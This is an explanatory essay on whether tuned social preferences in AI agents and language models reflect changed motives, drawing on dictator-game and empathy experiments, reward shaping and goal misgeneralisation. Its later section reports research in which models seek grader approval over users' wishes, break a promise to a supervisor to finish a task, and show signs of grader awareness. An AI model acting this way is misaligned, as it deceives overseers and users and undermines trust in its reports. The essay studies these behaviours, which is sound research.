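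All of this evidence about steering comes from two models released in 2024, with about seven and eight billion parameters, and current leading models are far more capable. A vector has to be built separately for each model, and its effects may differ between models as much as the effects of prompts do, so results from two models are weak evidence for a general claim. Outside researchers can't steer the leading closed models, because the companies behind them don't provide access to the models' internal activity.

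Each game was also a single decision with an anonymous partner, although some of the forgiveness scenarios described earlier rounds. The games therefore can't show whether a steered model would keep giving to a partner that never gives back.

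## What would show that a motive has changed, and not only behaviour?

Suppose Ann and Ben each give $20 a month to a homeless shelter that prints its donors' names in the local paper. Ann gives because she wants people to have somewhere to sleep, and Ben gives because he wants his neighbours to think well of him. They behave the same way, but their motives, the ends they act for, are different. Their dispositions, or stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, are only partly the same, because both give while the shelter prints the names but only Ann would continue if it stopped.

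Ben does want the shelter to receive his $20, because otherwise his name won't appear. Philosophers call this an instrumental desire, which is a desire for something as a means to something else. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the most common philosophical definition of altruism requires an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, so Ben's gifts are not altruistic, however large they are. SVO doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of desire, because someone who shares points on the slider to impress the researcher can get the same angle as someone who wants the stranger to have them.

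### Three views of what a preference is

The economist Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory in 1938. In the theory's strictest form, a preference is only a summary of choices. To say that Ann prefers giving $20 to keeping it means that she gives it when she could keep it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), treating two theories as equivalent if they predict the same choices. The best argument for this is that choices are publicly observable. If two explanations of Ann's giving agreed about every choice she could make, no choice could show that one was wrong and the other right.

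Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject this view, but they accept that it leaves little out in the simplest cases. If someone's choices are fully consistent and involve no risk, exactly one ranking of the options fits them. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, however, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest prefers the medium apple to the small one in the first choice and the small to the medium in the second. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may want the host's approval. Both explanations fit the choices, but they lead to different predictions about what the guest will do when the host leaves the room.

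The philosopher Gilbert Ryle took mental states to be dispositions, so on his view a motive is a disposition to act in certain ways across many circumstances, most of which never arise. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, Ben's motive differs from Ann's even if the shelter never stops printing names. This view explains, without assuming anything hidden, why knowing a person's motive helps to predict what they will do in a new situation. But what people do also depends on what they believe. Ann would stop giving if she thought the manager was stealing the money, so no list of actions corresponds to her motive alone.

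Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real inner states that cause choices. They argue that economists should accept these states as real because the best theories of decision-making assume them, just as physicists accept electrons, unless there is reason to doubt the theories. They also distinguish the evidence for a theory from its subject. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. Under mentalism, preferences can be real even if nobody can redescribe them in terms of brain cells.

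Mentalism may be closer to the dispositional view than it seems. Dietrich and List identify mental states at least partly by the roles those states play, such as motivating actions. If a preference were nothing more than such a role, a claim about someone's preferences would be hard to distinguish from a claim about their dispositions. The two views would still differ if distinct inner states could lead to the same behaviour in every circumstance.

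The choice of view affects what a change in an SVO score means. Suppose an ethics course raises someone's slider angle from 10° to 35°. On the strict revealed preference view, the person's preferences over those splits have changed, because the choices have. On the dispositional view, the six choices are a small sample of a larger pattern, so it matters whether the person is also more generous elsewhere. SVO correlates only modestly with cooperation, which is a reason not to assume that they are. On the mentalist view, the score is evidence of a mental state but can mislead, because the person may only have learned what the teacher hopes to see.

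### People who pay to avoid giving

The same problem affects the dictator game, which many economists have used as evidence that people care about others' payoffs. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had 40 Carnegie Mellon students each divide $10 with an anonymous receiver. After the students had decided, but before the receivers heard about the game, the researchers unexpectedly offered each student the option to take $9 and leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn about the game.

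Eleven of the 40 left, as did nine of 21 in a repeat of the experiment. Across both groups, 43 dictators had planned to give something, and 17 of them left and gave nothing. No fixed weight on the receiver's money explains this choice. A selfish dictator could have kept all $10, and one who cared even slightly about the receiver could have kept $9 and given $1.

By the time of the offer, however, the dictators could no longer change their original division. Someone who had planned to give $5 and regretted it could gain $4 by leaving. To test explanations of this kind, Dana and colleagues ran a private version with 24 more dictators. Receivers got any gift as an unexplained addition to their payment for another task, so they never knew that anyone had divided money with them. Thirteen dictators planned to give, and none of them left, although anyone giving $2 or more would have gained by leaving.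 In the ordinary game, three of the 18 dictators who had planned to give nothing also left, which cost each of them a dollar and got them only the receiver's ignorance in return.

Dana and colleagues suggest that many dictators give what they think the receiver expects:

utility = money available − gift − a × |expected gift − gift|

The number a measures how much the dictator minds departing from the receiver's expectations, and the formula does not include the receiver's payoff. Suppose the dictator thinks the receiver expects $5. If a is above 1, the dictator gives $5, just as someone who dislikes inequality might. If a is below 1, the dictator gives nothing and has a utility of 10 − 5a. Leaving gives a utility of 9, because a receiver who knows nothing expects nothing. The dictator therefore prefers to leave whenever a is above 0.2, whether or not they would otherwise have given.

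Real concern for receivers didn't disappear in the private game, where 54% of dictators gave something and the average gift was $1.79, compared with 70% and $2.49 in the ordinary game. The groups of students were small, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the sample seems to have included both people like Ann and people like Ben. Some participants said afterwards that they thought others expected them to keep all $10, so a few may have given less than they wanted to.

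### When taking is an option

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List (not the List who wrote with Dietrich) varied what dictators could do instead of what receivers knew. He gave every student $5 and each dictator another $5. In the basic game, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5. In other versions they could also take money from the receiver.

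| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, and everyone had earned their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If people cared only about the final payoffs, a new option could attract some of them, but it shouldn't make anyone switch between two old ones. Yet the median gift was $1 in the basic dictator game, and when dictators could also take a dollar, the median dictator neither gave nor took, even though giving nothing had already been an option. In a related experiment published in 2008, Nicholas Bardsley let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two, and also found that the option to take reduced giving.

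List thinks the menu changes the social norm. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the basic game, but it looks moderate once dictators can also take money. Alternatively, the option to take may make dictators feel entitled to the receiver's money, which would change their idea of what is fair. Under either explanation, a gift in one version of the game is weak evidence of how much the giver values the receiver's payoff.

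The results don't show that everyone is selfish either. When both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, 66% of dictators neither gave the receiver money nor took any, though each could have taken up to $5. A researcher who looked only at gifts would have missed this restraint.

### Empathy and an easy way out

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether people ever help for another's sake. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by his research group, compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns. If helping both relieves the victim and benefits the helper, we can't tell from the helping alone which goal the helper had. The solution is to change the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach one of the goals. For example, a student who loses interest in a subject once the grades are in probably wanted the grade.

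In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students watched a recording of an actor pretending to receive electric shocks. They thought they were watching another student, Elaine, live. Elaine seemed to find the shocks very hard to bear, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch her take eight more rounds of shocks. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with values either very similar to the student's own or very different.

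If students help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can leave. Among students who felt they had little in common with Elaine, about 64% took her place when they would otherwise have to keep watching her, but only 18% did when they could leave. Among students who resembled her, 82% took her place when they would have to keep watching and 91% did when they could leave, so being able to leave didn't reduce helping. Later experiments with other victims and other ways of escaping produced the same pattern.

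In 1986 Batson's group gave students notes from a lonely first-year student and offered them a chance to befriend her. Those who had imagined how she felt offered her more time than those who had read the notes objectively, whether or not anyone would know if they refused.

Defenders of egoism, the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested, can reply that students who felt for Elaine may have helped because they expected the memory of her to trouble them after they left the room. An experiment by Stocks and colleagues (2009) counts against this, because empathy still led people to help when they expected to be able to put the victim out of their minds. People who believe in an all-knowing God may also help because they expect divine punishment for refusing, however well the researchers protect their privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Batson's experiments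 don't rule this out.

A more familiar egoist explanation is that helping feels good. The economist James Andreoni called this feeling warm glow in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), and proposed that donors value the act of giving as well as what it achieves. These two motives can lead to different choices. Suppose the government taxes Ann $5 and passes it to the shelter. If she cares only about how much she and the shelter end up with, she will cut her monthly gift from $20 to $15, since both then have the same amount as before. If she also values the glow, she will cut her gift by less than $5, because paying a tax doesn't feel like giving.

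Batson's work has made the simplest egoist explanations unlikely for people who feel empathy, but ruling out egoism doesn't establish altruism. Someone may help because of a moral principle, a social norm or a habit, and the experiments did not test for these. Motives can also combine. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) argue for several kinds of prosocial motive, so it may be better to ask how much of someone's helping depends on each.

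### Four tests

Batson's method suggests a way to test any agent. A motive determines which changes in circumstances should change the behaviour, so a tester can alter one circumstance at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. The table shows the expected results for four kinds of giver who all behave alike at first.

| Test | Wants the other to benefit | Wants to be seen helping | Wants the glow of giving | Gives out of habit |
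|---|---|---|---|---|
| New means: the usual way of helping fails, but another would work | Switches | Switches if others will notice | Switches if the new way feels like giving | Doesn't switch |
| Lost benefit: the gift no longer helps | Stops | Continues if onlookers don't know | Continues if the act alone feels good | Continues |
| Secrecy: nobody can tell who gave | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
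| Rival goal: giving conflicts with something else the agent wants | Continues up to a price | Continues up to a price | Continues up to a price | May ignore the new cost |

To find out whether an appeal has changed a motive, the tester has to run the tests before and after it. If Ben's gift rises from $20 to $40 after the appeal, but he still gives nothing when the shelter leaves out the names, the appeal has probably changed only what he does in public. If he now gives $40 without the names, his motive may have changed, or he may instead have come to believe that his neighbours find out anyway. The tester therefore also needs to know what he believes.

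An agent's history of rewards doesn't settle what it now wants. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want other children to have toys for its own sake. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that such a desire can still count as a form of altruism, even though self-interested learning produced it.

One test is whether someone finds a new means to the same goal when the usual one is blocked. If the shelter's payment system breaks down and Ann brings blankets instead, she is following the goal rather than the routine. This is good evidence against a narrow habit, especially if she has never brought blankets before and nobody has praised her for it. But a broad habit of doing whatever people call helpful would produce the same switch. If she doesn't switch, the result is also ambiguous, since she may not know that the shelter needs blankets or may be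 unable to carry them. A tester can also offer a new means to the rival goal they suspect. Dana and colleagues let dictators exit the game, which was a cheaper way to avoid disappointing anyone than sharing the money. Batson let students leave, which was an easier way to end their own discomfort than helping.

**Lost benefit.** Suppose each dollar a dictator gives up adds r dollars to the receiver's payoff. Someone who puts a fixed weight w on the receiver's money gives only if w × r is above 1, so they never give when r is zero. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse players don't either, because they would never throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. An agent that still gives when it understands that its gift achieves nothing must have some other reason, at least in part. Stopping is weaker evidence of concern, because Ben would also stop if his neighbours knew that the money was going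 to waste, and so would someone whose warm glow depends on having really helped.

Secrecy can help test whether people give to protect their reputation. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon argues that just and unjust people would act alike if they had a ring that made them invisible. An ordinary dictator game offers less protection than the ring, because the receiver knows that somebody chose the split. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, came closer. Their receivers didn't know they were part of an experiment, and a double-blind design was meant to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to people. Giving that continues under these conditions is hard to explain by reputation, provided the dictators believe what the researchers tell them, but it may still come from habit, conscience or warm glow. A drop in giving doesn't show that concern was absent, because an audience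 can add to a motive that was already there.

**Rival goal.** Batson's group told students that the shocks they would take for the victim were "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who felt strong empathy then helped much less when they could easily leave. They may still have cared, since someone can want to help and want even more to avoid pain. The test measures how strong a motive is relative to another, but reveals little about what kind of motive it is. Ben, for example, might give up a great deal to protect his reputation. The slider is a mild version of the same test, since item 6 lets people give up 15 of their own points to add 35 to the stranger's. It measures willingness to share in one setting, where the researcher can usually see the answers, and doesn't cover the other three tests.

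## Do tuned agents pass those tests?

An agent trained in Cleanup on a mix of its own and others' rewards may learn to leave the apple field and clean the water. Its reward formula counts the others' apples, but the policy may have learned only to clean whenever waste is in view. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about an agent's motive from its reward formula.

### Does reward define the goal?

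Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. First, they argue that rewards can represent many different goals, including weighted combinations of several. A kitchen robot's reward could measure cleanliness, for example. Second, an agent in a complex environment can collect a lot of reward only if it has abilities such as perception, memory and social skill. The robot might have to predict messes and persuade children to make fewer of them. Third, trial and error is the most general way to learn such behaviour, so a powerful enough learner could acquire all these abilities.

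If this is right, a designer who adds others' rewards to the formula has made concern for others part of the goal, and a good enough learner will act accordingly. But Silver and colleagues are arguing about what agents can do, and they deliberately leave aside the agents' inner workings. To conclude that the agent wants the others to have apples, we need a fourth premise, that an agent which learns to collect reward also learns to aim at whatever the reward measures.

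Critics reject this premise because training makes whatever computation led to a well-rewarded action more likely to run in similar situations. In Cleanup, that computation might detect waste and move towards it without predicting anything about apples. Reward also correlates with many other things during training. If cleaning always leads to apples for others, an algorithm that selects for others' apples selects just as strongly for cleaning. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people care about that above everything else.

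The point about training applies best to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. An algorithm that predicts each option's reward and picks the highest does use reward when it chooses. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. Even so, a planner that has learned to predict reward from the wrong feature will pursue that feature. Language models differ because they have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that an agent in Cleanup would be unlikely to have.

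### Rewards that teach without changing the goal

Designers sometimes add rewards only to speed up learning, which they call reward shaping. It can go wrong, as in an example from Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the agent can gain a point per round trip forever without reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

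Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the potential rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting, a step back loses the 3 points that a step forward gained. A round trip then costs 2 points, as it did originally. Over a longer path, the potentials in between cancel out. For two steps, the total is:

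γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the bonuses for a whole episode add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the agent gets earlier feedback but the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the theorem to games with several players. Only bonuses of this kind leave the Nash equilibria unchanged in every game.

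Mixing in another player's reward generally changes the best policy, which is usually why designers do it. The earlier prisoner's dilemma ends after one move, so a potential-based bonus is the same whether a player cooperates or defects, and defecting remains best. Adding w times the other player's points, however, makes cooperating with a cooperator the better move once w is above 2/3.

There are exceptions. If both players always get the same reward, mixing only multiplies it by 1 + w. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, mixing multiplies each reward by 1 − w, so an agent with w below 1 should play exactly as a selfish one would. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt, hunting together and foraging separately both remain stable even when each agent weights the two rewards equally. Mixing helps there mainly by making the joint hunt easier to learn.

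An added reward can therefore change the best policy, make a policy easier to learn, or both. In Cleanup, guilt stopped producing cooperation when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, which suggests it worked partly by making cooperation easier to learn. A designer could separate the two effects by basing a potential on the agent's lead, so that the agent gains reward when its lead shrinks and loses the same amount when the lead grows back. This reward would leave the selfish equilibria unchanged. If agents still learned to clean and kept doing so after long training, the reward would probably have helped them find cooperation that was already in their own interest.

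The theorem is about which policies earn the most reward, so it can't show what a policy aims at.

### When a policy learns a stand-in

Experiments from 2021 and 2022 showed that an agent can learn to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was then moved to random places, agents often ran skilfully to the end of the level without collecting it.

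Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from a loss of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. More varied training made goal misgeneralisation less common. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level if training had placed the coins at random within the last fifth of it.

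A policy could score low on the rewarded goal simply because it is bad at unfamiliar levels. To check this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored policies on a stand-in goal that training had never rewarded. Policies that did poorly on the rewarded goal tended to do well on the stand-in, so they had kept their abilities.

In Cleanup, cleaning could be a stand-in for feeding the others, just as running right was for collecting the coin. A designer could test this by adding a second body of water whose waste doesn't affect the apples. An agent that aims to feed the others should ignore this water once it has learned the difference, while an agent that has only learned to clean would clean both.

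The reward itself can also be flawed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine people's final goals with things they want only as a means to those goals. For example, an agent that perfectly learned the goal set by a reward for each unit of waste removed would keep cleaning even if nobody benefited.

### Is the model playing a role?

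A language model's generosity may belong to a character that the model is portraying. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model trained on human text can write as many different characters, and the prompt narrows down which one it plays. In their example, the model is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. A person would choose one and stick to it. But if the user has the model reveal its object several times from the same point in the conversation, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. On this view, the generous choices of a model prompted to be generous don't show that the model itself cares about its partner, just as an actor's performance doesn't show that they love the person playing their spouse.

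Others think further training can give a model one main character whose tendencies persist across conversations. Such a character could have stable aims in the dispositional sense, even if it began as one role among many.

Both views have some support. Saponara and colleagues changed how models played by giving them a person's slider answers. But the models' own slider scores shifted with the order of the options. A model that only follows instructions would act on the person's answers whether or not it cared about the other player, so instruction-following could explain any preference set by a prompt.

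However, some tendencies evidently survive attempts to replace them. Some models kept cooperating when Leon and colleagues gave them selfish personas. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, to put users first, but early versions often went back to ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests.

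Models' descriptions of themselves may not match their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions and behave acceptably made their answers to personality questionnaires more stable, but those answers did not reliably predict what the models did in behavioural tasks. Persona prompts changed the answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour. The slider profiles may have worked better because they consisted of choices about points, much like the choices in the game. Steering can also produce a mismatch between what a model says and what it does. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector made a model sound more forgiving but act less forgiving.

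### Setting two aims against each other

A model may behave well because its developers want it to, or because it expects a good score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its output during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both motives lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second motive reward-seeking and measured it by changing what models believed about the grader.

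Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents written as though a belief about the grader's preferences were true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but never showed an AI acting on the belief, so the model had no behaviour to copy. If the prompt had described the grader's preferences instead, a capable model might not have believed the description or might have recognised a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

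Teaching one preference at a time did not work. One model, which earlier training had taught to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must favour that style too. Each set of documents therefore described two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

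gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Both styles are correct, so the task gives no reason to choose one. The main comparisons use log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further. An increase from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while one from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only about 1.4.

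To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. In the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute size.

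They then tested four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

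| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If Højmark and colleagues had tested only the condition in the last column, the late snapshot would have looked more honest than the early one. The results were similar on a task about falsifying reports. Models that another research group had trained to cheat on coding tests also sided more with the grader. On short Python tasks, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

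This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the models' choices, but not that approval was their ultimate aim. A model might seek approval only to avoid being changed, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these motives. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. The documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding no gap in a new model would be hard to interpret.

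The same design could test whether a model gives to help its partner or to look generous. Suppose the model can send red or blue tokens, which cost it the same. One copy learns from documents that blue tokens help partners more but evaluators consider red ones more generous, and another copy learns the reverse. If the model gives to help, each copy should send the colour it learned was more helpful, and if it gives to look generous, each should send the other colour. If it gives out of habit, the copies' choices should not consistently differ. Forgetting the documents would produce the same result, so the tester would have to check what each copy remembers.

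The tester would run this experiment before and after tuning to see what changed. If the model gave more tokens afterwards but chose the evaluators' colour more often, it would have become more generous but would give less weight to helping its partner relative to winning approval.

### The four tests

Researchers have rarely run the four tests on agents with a tuned social preference. Most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

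| Test | Set by reward | Set by prompt | Set by fine-tuning | Set by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New means | Untried | Partly passed | Mixed | Partly passed |
| Lost benefit | Untried | Weakly passed | Untried, with signs of failure | Tried only with a reduced benefit |
| Secrecy | Untried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Rival goal | Passed under the training rules | Mixed | Partly passed | Partly tried |

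**New means.** Hughes's and McKee's teams trained separate agents for each game, so an agent that had learned to clean never came across another way to help. A designer could teach agents several ways of making apples grow, leave one out of training, and then block the familiar ones. An agent trained without that variety might fail only because it didn't know what the new object did.

Language models can follow a description of an unfamiliar game, which makes them easier to test. Slider profiles affected play in the centipede game, although the profiles were about dividing points and the game is about when to stop. In the trust game, the moral model from Lu and Dhanda's team usually returned the money, but their self-interested model often did too. Zhang and colleagues derived their steering vector from the dictator game, and it also raised investments and contributions in other games. None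 of these experiments blocked the usual way of helping while leaving another open. A broad tendency to choose whatever sounds kind could explain much of the transfer.

**Lost benefit.** The last move of the zero-end centipede game comes close to this test, because passing leaves both players with nothing. Saponara and colleagues' models took rather than passed on that move more than 80% of the time, whatever their profile, so they hadn't simply learned to associate being prosocial with passing. But a selfish player would take too, so the only evidence of concern for the other player is that models with more prosocial profiles took slightly more often.

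Fine-tuned models might do worse, because Tennant and colleagues' models seem to have partly learned which label to choose. A game in which the move called "cooperate" helps nobody would test this directly.

Zhang and colleagues' steered model gave more even when the recipient got only a quarter of each dollar, but they did not test a version in which the recipient got nothing. They also sorted the model's strategic internal features by the words those features promote, classifying 67.4% as self-interest and 32.6% as fairness. This analysis also leaves the motive open because it has no separate category for the recipient's welfare, so it can't distinguish a wish to help from a preference for equal splits.

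**Secrecy.** Hiding a language model's choice from its partner removes only one audience, because the model could also be trying to please the user, the developer or a grader. Most models in Ma's study gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, which suggests that they gave partly because they expected to meet. GPT-5.4 cooperated less than GPT-5.1 in the centipede games, and Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have reduced the model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If so, some of the earlier cooperation may have been an attempt to please the user.

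Telling a model that nobody is watching may not stop it from acting as though it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic research on Claude Opus 4.8 in which about 5% of sampled training episodes showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered training reward. A tester could apply similar steering to a model tuned to be generous. If the model's giving hardly changed, a wish for the grader's approval would be a less likely explanation for it.

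A secrecy test for an agent in a grid game would hide its actions from partners that might otherwise respond to them. The test would be most informative for agents like Baker's, which learned to cooperate with partners that cooperated.

**Rival goal.** An agent trained on mixed rewards regularly has to choose between its own reward and others'. In Coins, McKee, Bai and Fiske's 45° agents may have weighed their gain of 1 point against the other player's loss of 2, or they may simply have learned to avoid the other player's colour. A designer could train agents on coins marked with various values, then test them on values they haven't seen. An agent that counts both rewards equally should take the other player's coin when it would gain more than 2 points.

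In one experiment, prompted models responded to how much they would lose by helping, but in another they did not do so consistently. In the centipede game, models with slider profiles generally took more often as passing required more concern for the other player. In Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, changing the scale of the penalties could reverse the effect of a cooperative persona, even though the relative loss from helping stayed the same. The fine-tuned moral model gave up points to return cooperation, but did so less often when mutual cooperation lowered the players' total.

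Zhang and colleagues also tested steering with a version of the dictator game in which each dollar given became $4 for the recipient. Comparing this version with the 25-cent one could help show what the vector changes. A player with $100 who values the recipient's money as much as their own should give everything when each dollar becomes $4 and nothing when it becomes 25 cents. A player who dislikes inequality strongly enough should give $20 in the first case and $80 in the second, because those gifts leave both players with the same amount.
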